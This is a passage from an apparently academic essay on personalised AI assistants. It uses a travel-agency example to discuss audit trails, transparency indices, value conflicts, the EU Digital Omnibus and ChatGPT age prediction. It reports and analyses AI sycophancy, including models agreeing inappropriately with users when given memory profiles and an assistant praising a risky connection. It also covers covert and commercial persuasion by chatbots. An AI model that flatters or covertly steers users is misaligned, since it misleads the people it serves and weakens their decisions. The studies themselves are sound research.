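Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a record for each output that contains the model version, the prompt, the retrieved material, the configuration and a measure of uncertainty. They found no standard format for it. For a personalised answer, the record must also contain the memories as they were worded at the time, the inferences and how each one affected the answer, and any later edits. The travel assistant's record must include the flights on offer as well, since they sell out.

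### The log for Ruth's list

Suppose Ruth complains on 20 March, and the agency has kept this record of her search:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 3 March, 19:42: flights to Lisbon, first week of May |
| Model version | 4.1 |
| System prompt | Version 31, including "favour low fares for customers on a budget" |
| Memories retrieved | "Asked about overnight coaches"; "Asked for help with debts" |
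| Inference used | Low budget, applied as a price limit of €120 |
| Flights received from airlines | 14, with prices and times |
| Output | The 5 flights under €120 |
| Later edits | 9 March: Ruth changes the second memory to "Brother has debts". 12 March: system prompt version 32 replaces version 31 |

Because of the edits, an employee who repeats the search on 20 March gets all fourteen flights. The record shows that the airlines offered the nine missing flights and the price limit removed them.

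The audit trail does not yet show why the model set the limit because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, such a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. The agency can look for the cause by restoring the old model, prompt and memories and rerunning the request. Suppose 46 of 50 runs produce a short list. Without the memory about coaches, 41 still do, but without the memory about debts, only 8 do. The misread question about debts would therefore be the main cause.

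The price limit is good evidence because the software recorded a value it had applied. The model's explanation of its choice would be weaker evidence. If the model had left out nine flights without setting a limit, only the repeated runs could have revealed the cause.

The agency can then use the log to find the people who made the decisions. An entry from February might show that a product manager approved version 31 after a test that measured bookings but not list length. The manager can explain the choice, and the agency has a reason to change its tests.

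Part of the evidence belongs to other companies. The memory provider holds the original conversation about debts, and the developer may have withdrawn version 4.1. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company publish signed references to its own entries, so that an auditor can check the links without seeing trade secrets, but these references cannot restore a deleted model. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that a deployer has no authority over the developer and must rely on its own choice of model, on contracts and on regulation. The agency should therefore agree with the developer in advance how long old versions will stay available.

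### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators. In the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues gave 13 companies an average of about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher than those that sell to consumers or to both, which is discouraging for users of personalised chatbots.

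The fall is partly due to a harder test, since the researchers replaced the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. Participation also dropped, with 30% of the companies contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some of the decline reflects a real drop in disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, and in 2025 it no longer did.

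Several indicators would help someone reconstruct an answer, including those on the system prompt, the model's change log, the rules for retiring old versions and the policy on keeping and deleting data. None of the 100 indicators specifically concerns what a product remembers or infers about its users, so a company could get full marks without telling Ruth anything about her list.

A more recent review, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), examined what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models after release. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers also put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about broader safety concerns, so a complaint like Ruth's could easily go uncounted.

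### When an audit becomes a formality

Critics object that a company can pass an audit without changing anything. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish ceremonial review, which ends in a signature, from substantive review, in which reviewers question the evidence. They warn that documentation is the cheapest safeguard and the easiest to mistake for accountability, and that a committee can keep meeting without ever changing a decision.

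The Digital Services Act is a large test of this objection because it requires the biggest platforms to publish risk assessments and outside audits every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the latest documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, built an AI research tool to help people search them. An audit may still be substantive even if it is hard to read, and publishing it at least gives critics something to check. But few users will learn from these reports how a platform treats them.

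The objection is strongest when the company controls the evidence. Ojewale and colleagues note that audit trails shift accountability from outside watchdogs to developers and deployers, and raise the question of who controls access to the logs. If the agency picks the auditor, pays the fee and selects the records, the auditor has a reason to be lenient and little chance of finding what the agency left out. An independent auditor would draw its own random sample of requests, run them again with the inferred income removed, and publish the result without needing the agency's permission.

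An auditor's independence would not by itself get Ruth her flights, because the agency could ignore the findings and keep the price limit. An authority with the power to compel changes could order the agency to remove the limit, tell the affected customers and undergo a second test some months later. The settlement over Meta's housing advertisements suggests that such power works, but also that the order must specify the right measure, because the gaps between groups narrowed while the same budget reached fewer people.

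## Adaptation that flatters or manipulates the user

Suppose the authority orders the agency to remove the price limit, so Ruth now sees all fourteen flights. The agency then instructs the assistant to praise customers' plans and agree with their opinions, because pleased customers book more. The agency discloses this instruction and the reason for it in a notice above the chat. The assistant flatters Colin and Ruth equally. The agency logs every compliment, and a named manager has to defend the practice to the authority, which can fine the agency.

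Ruth asks whether forty minutes is enough to change planes in Madrid on two separate tickets. The assistant calls the plan clever and efficient. Her first flight lands late, she misses the second, and the second airline owes her nothing.

This case supports an argument that transparency, fairness and accountability are not enough:

1. The notice tells customers in plain words what the assistant does and why, so the system is transparent.
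2. Everyone gets the same flattery, so the system is fair.
3. The manager must answer to an authority that can impose consequences, so the agency is accountable.
4. Ruth asked whether her plan would work, and the answer depended on what would please her. This wrongs her, whatever the notice says.
5. A system can therefore satisfy all three values and still wrong its users.

A defender of the three values could deny the first premise. Ruth knows from the notice that the assistant flatters people, but not which sentences are flattery, so the notice is little help in planning a trip. A more transparent assistant would add that it would have praised any plan. But an assistant that must immediately correct each false impression it creates might as well give the true answer. The defender could also point out that the authority may fine the agency for misleading customers. Accountability ensures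 that somebody judges the agency, but the authority still needs a standard for judging it, and a rule against misleading people comes from honesty.

A system is honest if its statements follow the evidence available to it and do not create false impressions. This definition avoids the question of whether a chatbot has beliefs. Autonomy is a person's ability to direct her life by her own reasons and values. Honesty and autonomy are connected. For example, Ruth cannot weigh the risk of missing her flight if the assistant has hidden that risk from her.

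### Whether informed users may choose flattery

One reply is that adults may choose to be flattered. Someone about to sit an exam may want to hear that she will do well, and a friend who insists on telling her the odds is not respecting her autonomy. On this view the fourth premise is false, because Ruth read the notice and kept using the assistant.

The reply is right about the exam, because a person who asks for encouragement knows what kind of answer she will get and isn't deceived by it. But Ruth asked for a fact, and she did not ask for a false one by ignoring a notice on a page she needed for booking flights. Even a user who does ask for flattery may find it hard to stop asking for it. If the assistant has told Colin for six months that he is an excellent judge of connections, he has less reason to think he needs criticism.

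Flattering a user can also affect people who never agreed to it, such as a sister the user has quarrelled with. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which sycophantic advice weakened people's intentions to act considerately in conflicts with others.

The reply also equates what people prefer now with what serves them. Ruth might give the compliment five stars on the day, then wish in May that she had received a warning. If the agency collects ratings right after each answer, it will record the five stars and never learn about the missed flight. Present preferences are still good evidence of what serves people, and a company that overrides them for the users' own good may just be imposing its own taste. A safer standard is what Ruth would want if she knew the facts about Madrid, because it corrects her information without changing her goals.

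### Manipulation, persuasion and helpful fit

Manipulation influences someone by exploiting a weakness in her judgement or by bypassing her judgement. Persuasion gives her reasons that she can weigh and reject. Helpful adaptation fits an answer to a goal she already has.

Suppose the assistant also sells travel insurance. Listing the policies that cover Ruth's asthma when she asks for one is helpful fit. Showing her how often airlines cancel flights on her route and arguing that a policy is worth €20 is persuasion. If the assistant has a record that her father once fell ill abroad, and it brings up sick parents just before showing the price, it is manipulating her. Everything it says may be true, and the policy may even be a good one, but the agency is selling it by using her anxiety, which is not evidence that the policy is worth buying.

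Appeals to emotion are not always manipulative. If Ruth regretted travelling without insurance last year, reminding her of that gives her a relevant reason to buy it. An assistant can also manipulate by omission, for instance by quoting the cancellation figures but leaving out that Ruth's bank card already insures her.

Manipulation in this sense can be open, as it was when the agency explained its countdown clock. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a system steers people openly. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better than the others on average.

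| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

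The warning and the "Sponsored" labels made no statistically significant difference to how many readers chose a sponsored book. The chatbot that steered openly also influenced more people than the one that hid its aim. A label that identifies the writer as an AI may do no better, since Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) report that labelling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects.

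Some people who chose a sponsored book may have heard a good reason to read it rather than been manipulated by the chatbot. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, this share fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. But people have little reason to reconsider a book worth about a dollar, and they might react differently to a €300 flight.

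### Memory and agreement

The agency in the example ordered its assistant to flatter, but chatbots also flatter users without being told to. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied whether having information about the user makes this worse. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used the researchers' chatbot for everyday questions, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each conflict ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

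The models answered without any context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change |

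The full conversations had a much smaller effect than the profiles on Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, raising the rate by 12, 2 and 4 points. On Llama, the conversations had the larger effect, raising it by 25 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues suspect matters more than the facts about the user. Two other results support this explanation. Conversations unrelated to the student also raised agreement in three of the models, and how well a model understood the student's personality made no significant difference. If they are right, a company could reduce flattery by rewriting that instruction, without deleting users' stored memories.

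A chatbot can praise a user it knows nothing about, but it needs to know something about her political views to reflect them. When Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, students found the explanations closer to their own views only to the extent that the model had guessed those views correctly.

The study could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots, which may work differently from the researchers' profiles. It also relied on Reddit readers to decide who was wrong. In ordinary use, the person asking is often right, and a measure that counts all agreement as flattery would penalise a chatbot for correctly agreeing.

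In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separate the two kinds of agreement. They first label each claim a user makes, for example as valid, refuted, contested or a personal experience that nobody else can check. A language model then rates the chatbot's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The response counts as inappropriate agreement only if the claim called for correction and the chatbot failed to challenge it. A sympathetic reply is fine if Ruth writes that her last trip exhausted her, but if she writes that airlines must always wait for passengers with separate tickets, the chatbot should challenge the claim. The automated grader agreed with the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

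In one study, 14 models answered 3,298 test messages written for invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. All 14 models showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the match between profile and user matters. The effect also shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

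The seven-point average is much lower than Gemini's 45, partly because it covers more models and is based on a stricter definition of failure. The invented profiles were also complete and consistent, unlike most real memories, so neither figure is an estimate of how often a commercial chatbot flatters its users.

The Meta study also suggests that users may get flattery they didn't choose. Without any user profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it. Someone who sounds certain about a forty-minute connection is therefore less likely to be told she is wrong, although she never asked the chatbot to keep quiet. The lawsuits by American states over chatbots that allegedly reinforced delusions concern an extreme form of this problem.

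### Whether people prefer answers that use their memories

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreeable answers in three collections of human choices between pairs of chatbot answers. Companies train chatbots on such choices, and a common explanation of sycophancy is that chatbots learn to agree because people choose the more agreeable answer. In the three collections, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where the user was right. But on moral claims that called for correction, visitors to a public website that compares chatbots favoured the more validating answer by 23 points, while annotators recruited across five countries slightly favoured the less validating one. What people prefer seems to depend a good deal on who they are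 and how researchers ask them.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested preferences for personalised answers more directly. Its 87 participants supplied memories and past questions from their own ChatGPT accounts. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with the memories and one without, and the participants chose between them.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
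|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

With the ordinary instruction, people tended to prefer Claude's and GPT's answers with memories but Gemini's without them. The researchers showed participants only pairs in which memory had changed the answer substantially, so the figures do not describe everyday questions, where memory may make no visible difference. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time.

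Other forms of personalisation may be more popular. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which users preferred answers from models fine-tuned on people's preferences, both to unpersonalised answers and to answers from models that only had user information in the prompt.

In the study of 87 people, an automated judge picked the answer that used memories in 67% of comparisons, while the participants picked it in 45%. A company that relies on such a judge could make its chatbot more personal than its users want and record the change as an improvement.

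People may dislike these answers partly because models use memories that are irrelevant to the question. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. When a stored preference should have been ignored, people recognised this 86% of the time and four models only 6% to 38% of the time, despite instructions to check whether each preference applied. The results give little support for the paper's conclusion that more capable models are worse at this, since the smallest model had the lowest score. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

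Personalised answers can also leave out useful options, as Ruth's short list did. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measure this as

useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|,

where A is the set of options that would be useful to a user and C the set the model recommends. If ten flights would suit Ruth and the assistant lists four of them, its recall is 0.4. Across 13 models, profiles and memories worsened the study's scores for narrowed options by 41.7% on average, for irrelevant personalisation by 45.9% and for sycophancy by 61.7%.

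### Whether personal data makes persuasion stronger

Critics of personalised AI often fear that a system that knows someone well can talk her into almost anything. In the best-known study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and gender, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. But that comparison changes both the debater and the personal data. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed an error in the comparison that isolates the data. GPT-4 with personal facts did not significantly outperform GPT-4 without them (P = 0.07), though the estimate still favoured personalisation. The experiment therefore leaves open whether personal data made GPT-4 more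 persuasive.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Personalisation had a real but small effect, moving opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no version of it added more than one point. Telling the models to offer facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling them to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so in this study inaccurate claims were a bigger concern than the use of personal data.

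Other experiments have found conflicting effects of personalisation on persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's personalities or politics were more persuasive than general ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals raised more for charity in one experiment but not in another, and that appeals personalised for the wrong person did worse than general ones. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people decide on a flood-protection budget for an invented city. An assistant that argued against the experts changed people's confidence most when it was neutral in tone and did not tailor its explanations. The tailored version said it would explain things "based on your background", which may have put people off.

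Most of these systems had only a few facts about each person, far less than a chatbot can collect in a year. Akbulut and colleagues came somewhat closer by having 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships over five days. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions felt no closer to it and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it. They did accept slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but the researchers had not planned that test in advance. Evidence on memory and persuasion is thin, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation. Small average effects could also hide large effects on a few people, such as a traveller whose grief or debts the system knows about.

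An AI system's opportunities to persuade someone may matter more than the personal data it holds about them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant for everyday use. For some participants, the assistant argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36. One reason is that 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never came across a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics.

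Customers come to a travel assistant to ask which flight to book, so it does not have to wait for a chance to influence their choice. Ruth's position is closer to that of the readers who asked a chatbot for a book. That chatbot nearly tripled the share of readers who chose a sponsored title, although it had no information about them beyond the conversation. The travel agency's assistant could still talk Ruth into the wrong flight even if the agency deleted every memory it holds about her.

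## How the values conflict and how conflicts can be settled

Deleting every memory would protect Ruth's privacy, but if the assistant then talked her into the wrong flight, she would have less evidence for a complaint. This is a value conflict, in which serving one value more fully means serving another less.

Redesigning a system may resolve a conflict between values, but a better design may not exist, or nobody may find it before the decision is due. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do* defends the common, stronger view that such conflicts come only from how people have built a system and disappear when they build it differently. It cites the institute's scientific director, Jeroen van den Hoven, who argues that nobody should carelessly sacrifice privacy for security, or security for privacy, without looking for a design that respects both.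 His advice is good because people often give up a value before they have looked for alternatives.

### Testing for bias needs sensitive data

Suppose the travel agency wants to know whether its assistant shows fewer flights to customers from ethnic minorities. It can't compare the groups without knowing who belongs to them, and most customers have never told it their ethnicity. EU law gives special protection to data about ethnicity, along with health, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects. Income data doesn't have this protection, so the agency could test for unfairness to poor customers under the ordinary data protection rules.

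The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to look for bias. The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced that rule with a new Article 4a. The permission now extends to companies that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems, which includes the agency and its chatbot. The agency may use the data only where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias that is likely to endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It also has to meet six conditions:

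- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The agency limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people see the data.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
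- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The Commission proposed a test of necessity, which the Council and Parliament both raised to strict necessity, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Critics still think the rule gives up too much privacy. Mondaq reports that European data protection authorities had raised concerns about the use of sensitive data in the original proposal. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, lists the processing of such data among the safeguards that the Omnibus "weakens or complicates".

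The rule is also weak on fairness. For systems that are not high-risk, it permits testing but expressly does not require it, so an agency that would rather not know whether its system is unfair can skip the test and cite privacy as the reason. Two of the conditions also make accountability harder. If no other party may see the data, an outside auditor apparently can't check the agency's test, and once the agency has deleted the data, nobody can repeat it.

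Those who think the conflict is only apparent can point to synthetic data, which Torkamaan and colleagues give as an example of how to avoid it. The agency could invent customers of different ethnicities and compare their lists. This protects the privacy of real customers, and Article 4a in effect requires the agency to consider it first. But as in any audit with invented accounts, the test covers only the details the tester thought of.

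The agency could also have software guess each customer's ethnicity, but wrong guesses hide part of the bias. Suppose the assistant shortens the list for 30% of one group and 10% of another group of equal size. If the software guesses correctly 80% of the time, the rate among customers it places in the first group is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%, and the rate among the others is 14%. The measured gap is 12 percentage points, while the true gap is 20. Guessing also repeats the kind of inference that Ruth objected to. New methods therefore reduce this conflict considerably, but some tests still require real data.

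### Evidence needs logs that users want deleted

The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. OpenAI was deleting some of these logs, often because users had asked it to. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI was reluctant and cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

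OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (OpenAI, 2025), it objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments to users. The order covered free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts but exempted Enterprise and Edu, so customers of those two versions kept the control over deleting their chats that other users lost. In a court filing, OpenAI added that by the publishers' own estimate only 0.006% of the data might be relevant.

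The case for the order was that deleted chats might differ from the rest. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If they do, the remaining chats would make infringement look rarer than it was. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Judge Wang had stressed that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever".

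The order lasted until the autumn. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) describes the compromise that the court approved on 9 October. As of 26 September, OpenAI no longer had to preserve new logs, except those from selected accounts. It still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In October, OpenAI said that it still held limited data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access.

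A second order in the same litigation required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. Judge Stein affirmed it in January 2026 and found that Judge Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the material, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that persuaded the court: the sample was a tiny part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a protective order restricts how the parties may use the chats. If the publishers' estimate of 0.006% held for this sample, about 1,200 of the 20 million conversations would be relevant.

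Judge Wang's question in January raised the possibility that the publishers and users were not really in conflict, since a sealed or anonymous log might satisfy both. Sealing prevented the most obvious harms, but users who deleted chats wanted them gone, and a later order could still open a sealed copy. Removing names protects people less in a chat than in a spreadsheet, because someone may mention their job, town and illness in a single message. The parties could have avoided much of the conflict by agreeing on a narrower set of accounts at the start, but they agreed on one only after OpenAI had kept months of deleted chats.

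Ruth's own complaint against the travel agency is easier to handle. The audit trail for her list contains the note about debts, and she may want the note deleted. Because the evidence would help her, she can decide whether to keep the note, and her brother has no say even though it is about him.

### A readable profile can reach the wrong reader

Letting Ruth inspect her profile makes the assistant more transparent to her, but anyone who picks up her unlocked phone can inspect the profile too. Torkamaan and colleagues mention partner abuse as a continuing problem with phones whose security and privacy controls are hard to use. A profile page could make this worse. A jealous partner would need hours to read a year of chats, but only a few seconds to read a summary saying that Ruth is looking for a one-way ticket and a flat of her own.

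The agency could hide the page behind a second password. This would stop a curious colleague, but not a partner who knows Ruth's passwords or forces her to enter them. The agency could also leave the most dangerous conclusions off the page, but then Ruth could not correct them. The safest solution for her is for the assistant never to draw such conclusions, because then there is nothing to hide or show. This removes the conflict but sacrifices some personalisation, and it works only for inferences the agency can do without.

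Seeing a profile can also hurt the person it describes. Some participants felt uncomfortable when they saw how a chatbot had classified them. The reply is more convincing here. The agency can let Ruth choose whether to look at her profile, and it can write "may prefer low fares" instead of "poor" if that is all the system has recorded. If the agency softens the wording but still treats her as poor, it is misleading her to protect her feelings.

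### Controls can move the blame to the user

Settings give users more control over a system, but they also let the company blame someone else when something goes wrong. For example, ChatGPT's parental controls allow parents to link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours, switch off memory and receive alerts if the child seems to be in danger. If a parent never linked the accounts, the company can point to that as the reason these protections weren't in place.

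A parent who does use the controls may still get no warning. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. On an account linked to a parent, a tester posing as a 13-year-old spent 15 minutes writing about harming herself without triggering an alert. Longer conversations, some lasting an hour, triggered none either. The group wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company fixes such faults, so it has an interest in the results. Other protections did work in its tests. But if the alerts are this unreliable, parents who trust them may watch their children less closely.

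Courts can also hold users' choices against them. When Judge Stein affirmed the order to produce 20 million chats, he stressed that users had given their data to OpenAI voluntarily, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. Six months earlier, he had allowed the inference that some users delete chats to hide an infringement, though he did not accuse any particular user. Under the two rulings, users had little protection whether they kept their chats or deleted them.

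Control and accountability conflict much less than they appear to, because they can apply to different decisions. A parent decides when a child may use the chatbot, while OpenAI sets the default, determines whether the alert works and decides how clearly to describe the limits. If each party is accountable for its own decisions, adding a setting does not reduce the company's duties. Control and accountability do conflict when a setting requires a judgement that users can't make. The agency would still be responsible for Ruth's short list even if it offered her a slider marked "inference strength".

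### Individual benefit and equal treatment

A company can often make personalisation more accurate for some people by accepting worse results for others. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' study of sleep apnoea screening, for example, using age and sex helped four groups of patients and harmed two. Torkamaan and colleagues note that distributing benefits fairly can lower a system's overall accuracy.

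In that case, the clinic could do better by using the personalised model for the four groups that gain from it and the general model for the two that lose. No group would be worse off, and by the study's figures the overall error would be about 19.1%, compared with 19.4% if everybody got the personalised model and 20.4% if nobody did. The clinic would have to check this on new patients.

Inequality can grow even when everyone gains. Women aged 30 to 60 and men over 60 both do better with the personalised model, but the gap between their error rates widens from 19.3 to 20.9 percentage points. People who value equality for its own sake will object. The standard reply is that closing the gap by giving the men worse predictions would help nobody. That seems right for a medical test, but it is less convincing for goods that people compete for, because an advantage for one person then puts others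 at a disadvantage.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

Some conflict therefore remains after a search for better designs, and somebody has to decide what to do about it. Torkamaan and colleagues describe four approaches, which they take from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel:

1. Weigh and maximise. Give each value a weight, score the options and choose the highest total.
2. Set minimums. Choose an option that is good enough on every value.
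3. Redefine the requirement. Find another way to state what a value demands, so that the demands no longer clash.
4. Invent a way round. Develop a new method that serves both values, such as synthetic data for fairness tests.

The first two can recommend different options. Suppose the travel agency has three ways of testing its assistant for ethnic bias and scores each from 0 to 10.

| Way of testing | Privacy | Fairness | Sum |
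|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Use only invented customers | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Ask volunteers to state their ethnicity | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Require every customer to state it | 3 | 8 | 11 |

The invented customers have the highest total score. Requiring a score of at least 5 on each value rules out that option because the test is too weak, and rules out the compulsory question because it is too intrusive. The volunteers are the only remaining option.

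The agency might try to rescue the volunteers by giving fairness more weight. If w is the weight of privacy, an option's total is

w × privacy + (1 − w) × fairness.

The invented customers win when w is above 0.4, and the compulsory question wins when it is below 0.4. At exactly 0.4, all three options score 6. No choice of weights makes the volunteers, the middle option, the sole winner, so an agency that only adds up scores has no reason to prefer them, even if most people would. This is because adding lets a high score on one value make up for a low score on another, which a minimum score would prevent.

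Minimums have their own faults. Two of the options would meet a minimum of 4 and none would meet a minimum of 7, so the result depends on which minimum the agency chooses. A strict minimum of 5 would also reject an option that scored 10 and 4.9 in favour of one that scored 5 and 5. It makes sense to use minimums for whatever a person has a right to, and to weigh up the other considerations.

European and American institutions have settled such conflicts both by setting minimums and by weighing one value against another. Article 4a mostly sets minimums, so a company that fails to delete the data can't make up for it by finding a lot of bias. Judge Stein approved weighing privacy against relevance. The October compromise relied partly on redefining what was demanded, from all deleted logs to those of selected accounts.

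Redefining a value is the easiest method to abuse. The agency could define fairness as never reading a field called "ethnicity". This definition requires no sensitive data, but it would let the assistant shorten the lists of flights it shows to customers with certain surnames. A useful test is whether the new requirement addresses the original complaint. A rule that no inference may remove a flight from anybody's list passes this test, and the agency can check compliance without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

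### Age prediction in ChatGPT

A company whose chatbot talks to both adults and children must either tell them apart or treat them alike. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (September 2025), Altman announced that OpenAI would estimate users' ages from their behaviour. He wrote that the company's principles were "in conflict" and that it would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. If unsure of a user's age, the company would treat them as under 18.

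#### How it works and how it fails

OpenAI began rolling out its age prediction system to ordinary accounts in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses how long an account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. The estimate can change, so the system may move a user out of the adult version after months of use, even if they gave their date of birth when they signed up.

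Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed users whom its system classifies as minors in a separate version of ChatGPT, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026). This version limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous challenges and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. It encourages teenagers to work through homework step by step instead of just getting answers. The chatbot must not use romantic language or suggest that it has feelings. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of youth and families as saying that it should not call itself a friend either. OpenAI shows no advertisements in this version.

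The system makes errors in both directions. It classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that Keegan summarises in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, though the rate may have changed since. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults getting stuck in the teenage version but gives no rate.

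Even a low rate of mistaking adults for minors would affect many adults. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and that the system misses 12 of them and misjudges 5% of the adults. The teenage version would then have 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of its users would be there by mistake. The signals might also lead the system to mistake a man for a pupil if he opened his account last month and asks about algebra every afternoon to help his daughter.

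#### How an adult can appeal

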